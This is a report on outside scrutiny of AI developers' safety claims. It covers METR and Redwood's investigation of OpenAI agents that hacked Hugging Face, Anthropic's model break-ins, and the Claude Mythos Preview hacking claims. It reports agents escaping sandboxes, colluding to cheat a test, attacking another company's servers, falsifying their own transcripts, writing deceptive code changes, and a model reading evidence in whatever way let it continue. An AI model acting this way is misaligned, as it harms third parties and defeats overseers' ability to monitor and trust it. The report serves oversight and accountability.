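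Developers can adopt parts of these reforms without waiting for a law. A developer could ask a body it doesn't fund to choose the assessor from a list of qualified candidates. The developer could then pay the full fee in advance and appoint the assessor for three years, with no right to dismiss it over its findings. The six companies due to hire external auditors under the White House Accord could put these terms in their first contracts.

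## Reporting an incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and agreed with them beforehand on a short list of questions. OpenAI also wrote its own report, and both came out on 26 August 2026. Readers can therefore compare a developer's account of a serious incident with one by outsiders who saw some of the same evidence.

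### From Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's admission

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking test, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the METR and Redwood Research report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat on the test. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test would be scored. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but most went ahead anyway.

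Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and published a notice of a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

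OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July.

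OpenAI warned the victim on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. The reporting was about as fast as anyone could ask, but the attack had already been over for a week because of the delay in noticing that anything was wrong.

The admission is only weak evidence that OpenAI is candid, because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive. A candid company always admits an incident like this. A secretive one admits it 80% of the time if the victim can probably trace the attack, but only 10% of the time if nobody else knows. An admission should then raise the reader's belief that the company is candid from 50% to 56% if the victim can probably trace the attack, and to 91% if nobody else knows.

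OpenAI's August report contains some relatively convincing admissions. Around late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a software service it ran for them. It took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

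These episodes make OpenAI look careless, but the company commented mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Readers can't tell whether OpenAI missed other warnings, because METR and Redwood did not examine how its staff had responded.

### METR's guide to investigating incidents

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, METR published a guide to how outside researchers could investigate this kind of incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted developers to systematically track misbehaviour by their AI agents and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments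 or faked results.

The guide asks investigators to establish what happened, whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, can't fully answer these questions. METR therefore wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They can rerun a model in the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaves differently. Training data can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded similar behaviour.

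METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months but thought a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. It agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation the day after it published the guide.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
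- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator control of the software service on 26 June and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The chosen period is sensible for a study of the attack itself, but it leaves out the warning signs in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July.

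OpenAI first planned a two-day visit starting on the evening of 29 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 more, and late on the last day it handed over all 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

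On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. They also offered to continue without it, provided they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would take much longer, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

During that visit, the investigators measured the gap by picking messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had provided contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, so the investigators may have missed entire kinds of behaviour that didn't look like one.

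OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the main message board, a rule simple enough for them to check. They now had about 1,300 transcripts. When they repeated their test with 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author.

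METR and Redwood learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the first or second visit, their report would have missed this.

Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the investigators in some depth, and the company supplied about $400,000 worth of free tokens for analysing the data. By the last visit, it had raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

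But the investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, since the model had just broken into another company's systems. OpenAI could have kept an isolated copy for supervised experiments, although this would have taken time to set up safely.

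### Using AI to investigate AI

The investigators could not have read all the evidence themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript was 2 million tokens long, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish 1,300.

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, they had the model search every transcript, list relevant passages and rate the importance of each. Other agents then read and summarised the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest. The investigators checked some of the underlying text by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it.

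Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The investigators' AI agents were also too credulous. In one transcript, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the transcript did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators worried that such summaries made the agents in the transcripts seem better intentioned, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

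GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it. They had little choice of model, because sending OpenAI's secret transcripts to a competitor's model would have created a new risk. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid both problems, though it might be less capable and could share some of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots.

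Anthropic had similar trouble when it investigated its models' break-ins that summer. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some that contained another incident. Anthropic later tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the incident that most worried Anthropic, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that claim as true.

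Investigators could measure this weakness by adding, say, 20 transcripts containing known deception to the real ones and counting how many the AI finds. If it finds only six, they should suspect that the real number of cases is more than three times the number it reports. Reading a random sample by hand is less useful for rare behaviour. If 1% of transcripts contain serious deception, a person who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing none of it.

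Some of the report's findings depend less than others on the AI agents' judgement. A falsified record is fairly easy to confirm once found, because the output doesn't match the command. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it relies on an easily fooled model to detect deception and on the agents' written reasoning to show their motives.

### The two reports compared

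OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI mainly explains how the break-in happened and what the company will change, while METR and Redwood focus on how the agents behaved.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all from 7 July |
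| Main questions | How the agents got out, why safeguards failed and what to change | What the agents did, why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions |
| Missed warnings in May and June | Describes several | Out of scope |
| Causes in training | Training sometimes rewarded similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 exchanged messages; about 700 joined the attack |
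| Falsified records | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | False output in about 7% of transcripts |
| Whether agents alerted people | Not reported | A few considered it; none did |
| Damage to Hugging Face | Describes it in detail | Relies on the two companies for technical details |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Describes it | Out of scope |
| Remedies | Sets out a four-part plan | Out of scope |
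| Whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Not covered, though OpenAI tested whether its usual safeguards would have helped | Not covered |
| Outside rating of severity | None | None |

The reports agree that impossible tasks contributed to the incident. METR and Redwood found from the agents' reasoning that many looked for ways to cheat after deciding that they could not solve their task as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These findings are more convincing together because they come from different kinds of evidence.

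The reports seem to conflict about falsified records. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the record show a false result. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but the false results were in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators. Neither report explains the difference, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust OpenAI's monitoring.

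OpenAI's account also differs from METR and Redwood's on the agents' motives. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers. METR and Redwood had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scoring system and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If they are right, most of these agents were trying to work out how to fool whoever checked their work, which makes the attack more worrying than ordinary cheating.

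METR and Redwood could not resolve these differences because they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, although OpenAI had read several drafts of theirs. Their scope also did not include confirming anything in OpenAI's report or in its talk about the incident, given in August at the Black Hat security conference. If each side had sent the other its finished text a few days before publication, they could have added a short note on where they disagreed and why.

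Nobody outside OpenAI gave the incident a formal severity rating, although the rating is the part of the message that a developer has the most reason to leave to a third party. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but made clear that this was a personal opinion and not METR's.

### Criticisms and replies

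A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then "taking full credit" for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence of US air crash investigators, and suggested that if companies would not grant this voluntarily, the law should require it after any incident above a set severity.

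The criticism of the scope is well founded, because METR and Redwood agreed not to assess the subjects on which OpenAI's staff had the most to lose: OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and remedies. The investigators could report embarrassing facts about the models, but could not report whether the staff on call on 27 June had good reason to let the test continue.

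The scope even kept them from investigating an explanation they heard from an OpenAI researcher, that the agents might have obeyed one another because they had been trained to work together in certain cases. OpenAI's own report later gave a similar explanation, which readers have to take on trust.

Three investigators could not have covered all of this in six days. OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and a quick study of the agents' behaviour was more useful at that stage than a shallow study of everything. These reasons justify a narrow first investigation, but someone independent still needed to examine the rest afterwards.

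Readers may also give OpenAI's report undeserved credit by assuming that METR and Redwood approved it, because OpenAI wrote that their work had informed its analysis and the two reports appeared on the same day. OpenAI did accurately describe their work as an assessment of the models' behaviour, and the investigators also tried to prevent confusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary with the same title as the full report, repeated that they had neither seen nor checked OpenAI's account.

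The distinction affects how much to believe some of OpenAI's most reassuring statements. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reported that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the software and instructions it gives to customers. METR and Redwood checked neither claim. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but its report includes no statement from CrowdStrike about which findings it confirmed.

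It is harder to assess how much the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They visited by invitation and had to ask OpenAI for data they could not look up themselves. OpenAI commented on four successive drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

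The investigators acknowledge that this relationship influenced them. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter, but the admission suggests the report is more likely to understate OpenAI's failings than exaggerate them.

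The two return visits are the best counterevidence. OpenAI could have let the investigators publish after two days, based only on the small set of transcripts it had chosen. Instead, it gave them over four times as many, which led to an unflattering discovery about its records.

OpenAI may have offered the larger set of data to avoid embarrassment as well as out of goodwill. The investigators had told OpenAI that they would describe any important gaps in the data, and they wrote in their draft of 7 August that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI made its offer five days later, so the right to describe missing evidence may have helped the investigators obtain it. OpenAI has not said whether this influenced its decision, and it may simply have needed the time to collect the data.

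The investigation also revealed facts that were missing from OpenAI's report: how many agents had joined the attack, that some had falsified parts of their transcripts, and that none had tried to alert a person. These findings show the investigation's value, since a developer had little to gain from volunteering them.

METR and Redwood call the exercise an excellent precedent. It showed that a developer can let outsiders read the raw reasoning of its unreleased models within days of discovering an incident. But other companies can also copy its bad terms. A developer that wanted to appear open could cite this case to justify choosing the dates, excluding its own decisions from the scope and keeping the right to redact.

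### How the terms measured up to METR's guide

By the standards of METR's own guide, the investigation was a good early study of the agents' behaviour but only a small part of a full investigation. Six of its seven questions closely matched ones in the guide. The investigation did not cover the wider pattern of behaviour, what the agents might have done in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training.

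The investigation met the guide's call for independent researchers to lead or review the work, but only for the part the investigators were allowed to examine. The guide recommends that investigators run the main model, which they could not do. They did not analyse its training data, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it trained and used the model. The guide expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigators had six days on site, although they continued to write and revise for almost four weeks.

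Access to the main model could have changed their conclusions about the agents' motives. Anthropic showed how this could happen when it studied the break-ins by its own models. In July it had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that Claude seemed to have attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation.

Anthropic then reran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude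 said.

METR and Redwood had to rely on the same kind of written reasoning to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They could not test those explanations by rerunning the main model, so their claims about motives are more provisional than their claims about actions. After a future incident, a developer could preserve the model in a secure environment and let investigators propose experiments and watch its staff run them.

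### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. The models were taking part in hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, but an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly and left them connected to the internet.

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would help it answer the guide's question about wider patterns. Employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI first planned. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

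In August, before the investigation had properly begun, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR when it found the set that its first search had missed. Through these transcripts it discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider can evidently make a developer check its own work more thoroughly, although Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth incident anyway.

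Anthropic's new account is also harsher than its first. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and mostly blamed the faulty setup. By September it considered them serious and described the models' behaviour as reckless. A developer can therefore disclose the facts of an incident promptly and still misjudge its cause and severity at first.

METR had not listed a report on the four incidents by 23 November. In October, it had published a review of the claims about misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that METR's November report on Anthropic's research was not part of the incident investigation. Eight weeks from a September start would have ended between late October and late November, so METR may have been using an extension, or may have finished its on-site work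 and still been writing.

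## Checking a claim that may look like advertising: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic warned that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerously good at hacking. Unlike the company's break-ins, which were bad publicity, this warning could also serve as an advertisement, because such a model is very good at understanding software, a skill many customers pay for.

### What Anthropic claimed

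The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but it let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. In June, the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

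Limiting who could buy the model probably cost Anthropic money, which suggests its concern was sincere. But the restricted model was still a product. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and published the prices they would pay afterwards. It also reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores in the abstract of the model's system card.

The announcement combined two abilities: finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could misuse, and writing exploits, which are working methods of misusing them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's technical evidence for both.

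The researchers' clearest evidence on exploits involved flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in part of the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. In another test, they ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the resulting crashes from 1 (basic) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

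Outsiders could check very little of this. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its secret reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash from April. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw was serious. An outside expert could have read the reports in April and given an opinion on how serious the flaws were.

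### Who called it hype, and why

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) had reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies.

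Other critics had less to gain, including Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI companies. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had made the model's job easier by turning off "sandboxing", which confines a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors, and that in a simplified setting, models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what it did.

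The sandboxing objection is a good reason not to treat the 181 successes as 181 ways into a real computer. It does less to weaken the comparison with Opus 4.6, because both models were given the same test.

Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* later described a routine of "scare, hype, release". He traced it to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and noted that some of the people involved had since moved to Anthropic. This history is suggestive, but a company that sincerely feared its model would also warn people, restrict the model while it built safeguards, and then release it, which is roughly the plan Anthropic described in April.

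*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie, complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Schneier and Lie considered the restriction evidence that Anthropic was serious, but they wanted to know how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. If a model raised thousands of false alarms, many skilled people would still be needed to check its work. They called for independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. Schneier was harsher in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, where he said many smaller models were just as capable.

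In April, Anthropic had only partial evidence on how often the model raised false alarms. Its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic later published more useful figures for open-source software. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% of all the findings were real flaws of high or critical severity.

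So the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because in the procedure Anthropic described in April, the model screened its own reports before any person saw them. The outside firms could measure how many false alarms got through the screening, but not how many real flaws the model had wrongly discarded.

### Fresh tests by the UK institute

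The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had direct access to the model and ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

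AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all of them. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. Neither simulation had people defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

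Another limitation of the test became clear after AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times, the same as the older version of Mythos Preview.

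With ten attempts each, a difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance, although finishing Cooling Tower at all was new. The larger problem is that people could reasonably use AISI's April result to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic's partners had a stronger version. The Alignment Research Center faced the same problem with GPT-4 in 2023. Outside testers should therefore state exactly which version they tested, and the developer should confirm whether customers will get that version.

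AISI's tests were also becoming too easy. AISI estimates the length of hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026, it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

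### Epoch AI's review of the public evidence

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined whether the claims held up, without testing the model itself. It combined scores from about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025.

The version of Mythos Preview that partners received reached a score in April that the trend line predicted for about November, which put it about seven months ahead. The 90% confidence interval runs from three to 13 months, so the jump was probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

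This result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was more than another small step in writing exploits. It also shows the weakness of relying on one benchmark. Newport relied on CyberGym in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, where he saw only solid incremental progress in a rise from 66.6% to 83.1%. Epoch AI thought that the best models had nearly reached the highest possible score on that test. Scores close to the maximum can't rise much, even if a new model is much better.

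However, a review of public evidence has the same gaps as that evidence. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. AISI ran one of them, but another was Anthropic's own benchmark. Readers who distrust Anthropic would learn more from an index that left out every score the company supplied.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But companies had also started spending far more on the search, partly because of Anthropic's free credits. A company that searches three times as much of its code with an old model may find three times as many flaws.

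Partners' praise does not settle the question either. Amazon's cloud business, for example, which sells access to Mythos Preview, reported that the model was better than earlier ones. The security company AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE also has a commercial interest, and recognising a flaw in a simplified setting is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

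The most informative negative result came from curl, a widely used data transfer program that its maintainers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools, and Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have.

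That inference now looks doubtful. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort then found 18 more flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low. Mythos Preview had missed these in its earlier search. The result is evidence against the idea that the model finds nearly everything, but one search of one program cannot show how it compares with other models.

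### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic had faced similar doubts five months before it announced Mythos Preview. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers tricked its coding tool, Claude Code, into helping them attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers. It reported that a small number of the attacks succeeded and that AI had done 80–90% of the work.

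Anthropic was partly making an embarrassing admission that spies had misused its product, but it also argued that the abilities they had exploited made Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. Its statement that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up is more convincing, because it makes the product look worse.

Many security researchers wanted more evidence. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) noted that Anthropic's disclosure lacked "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Government agencies had recently published such traces for another Chinese campaign. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that nobody outside the company knew how often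 people had to intervene or which tasks AI had really accelerated.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. He also said that people had done the hardest part of the operation, which was building the software that directed Claude.

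This makes the figure of 80–90% hard to interpret. Suppose AI carries out 900 of an attack's 1,000 actions, but people spend 300 hours building the software and 20 hours supervising. AI has done 90% of the actions, yet the attack still needed 320 hours of skilled human work. Anthropic's figure covered "tactical" work, a qualification that is easy to leave out of a headline.

An outside body could have confirmed several things without naming victims or teaching anyone how to repeat the attack:

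- how many of the targets had confirmed an intrusion themselves
- how Anthropic calculated the 80–90%, and whether it counted the work of building the software
- how many of Claude's claimed successes were real, in a random sample from the logs
- how many organisations had received the indicators, and when
- whether a government intelligence agency agreed that China was responsible, and how confidently

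Anthropic's logs covered only the hackers' use of Claude, so an investigator would have needed the victims' records to learn what other tools the hackers used. A government cybersecurity agency would have been better placed to obtain those records than a private assessor.

An outside editor might also have caught a mistake. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which describes a far slower attack.

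Anthropic has since published somewhat more detail. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers cases from the previous eight months. The report includes snippets of malicious code and of the prompts people used, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. This meets part of Easterly's request, but Anthropic still chose which cases and snippets to show.

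### How readers misunderstand outside findings

Involving an outsider does not guarantee that the public will be accurately informed. AISI had written that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because it had not tested the model against any. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks. A company that read only the news story might have thought itself safer than AISI's evidence justified.

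Reporting mistakes can also exaggerate danger. CyberScoop reported that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few successes. Even Schneier, while criticising Anthropic's evidence, described the Firefox result as 181 usable attacks based on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and 181 was the number of successful attempts.

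METR (2025) described how it had tried to prevent such misunderstandings when it published a surprising result of its own. In its experiment, experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Many of METR's researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that people would take the result as proof that AI was useless.

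METR considered a chart title that stressed how much the programmers had overestimated their speed. METR had stronger evidence for the overestimate than for the slowdown, and expected it to apply more widely. But METR would then have been playing down a real result because the result didn't fit its view of AI, which might have been wrong. It put the slowdown in the title instead. Since many people would see only the chart, it added as much context as it could about the programmers, their projects and the size of the study.

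METR had learned from an earlier mistake. When it published a trend in the length of tasks that AI could complete, many readers thought the trend applied to all tasks, not only to software tasks that a computer can score. METR had explained this limit at length in the paper but later wished its blog post had been clearer. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the technical report but criticised METR's blog and tweets for leaving out the report's warnings.

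METR now tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report. AISI could have summarised its first test in a sentence such as "Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network with no defenders in three of ten attempts; we have not tested it against defended networks." A journalist could shorten this, but would find it harder to present the lack of testing as evidence that defended networks are safe.

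Commentators who explain a finding to a wide audience also need to correct themselves. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, made a video about Mythos Preview within days of the announcement and later considered whether the video had been too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

### Preparing the next announcement

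A developer that expects people to call its warning advertising can split the warning into claims that outsiders can test separately. The evidence for the claims about Mythos Preview differed greatly from claim to claim.

| Claim | Outside evidence so far | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| It writes exploits much better than earlier models | Epoch AI: about seven months ahead of trend | An outsider repeats the Firefox experiment with both models and publishes every attempt |
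| It finds more flaws than earlier models | Unclear, because spending rose too | Both models search the same code with the same budget |
| The flaws it reports are real and serious | Outside firms confirmed 62% of 1,752 as high or critical | Experts check a random sample, including reports the model discarded |
| It can take over a network by itself | AISI: yes, in some attempts, if nobody defends the network | The same attempt against active defenders |

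Separating the claims would also have helped Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, published in May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most in their internal testing. Outside evidence is also strongest for that ability. An announcement that led with it and described the advantage in finding flaws as uncertain would have given critics less to attack.

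The developer should also label its evidence by who has seen it. In April, anyone could examine the few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, contractors had checked 198 reports, and readers had only Anthropic's word for the Firefox result. Readers need these labels for as long as the evidence stays secret, which may be a long time. Five months after the announcement, VulnCheck, a security company, calculated from Anthropic's public ledger that only 9.8% of the findings had reached maintainers.

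An outside result is most useful if it appears with the announcement, before people have made up their minds. The developer and assessor should agree in advance that the assessor will publish whatever it finds, including failures and the scores of older models.

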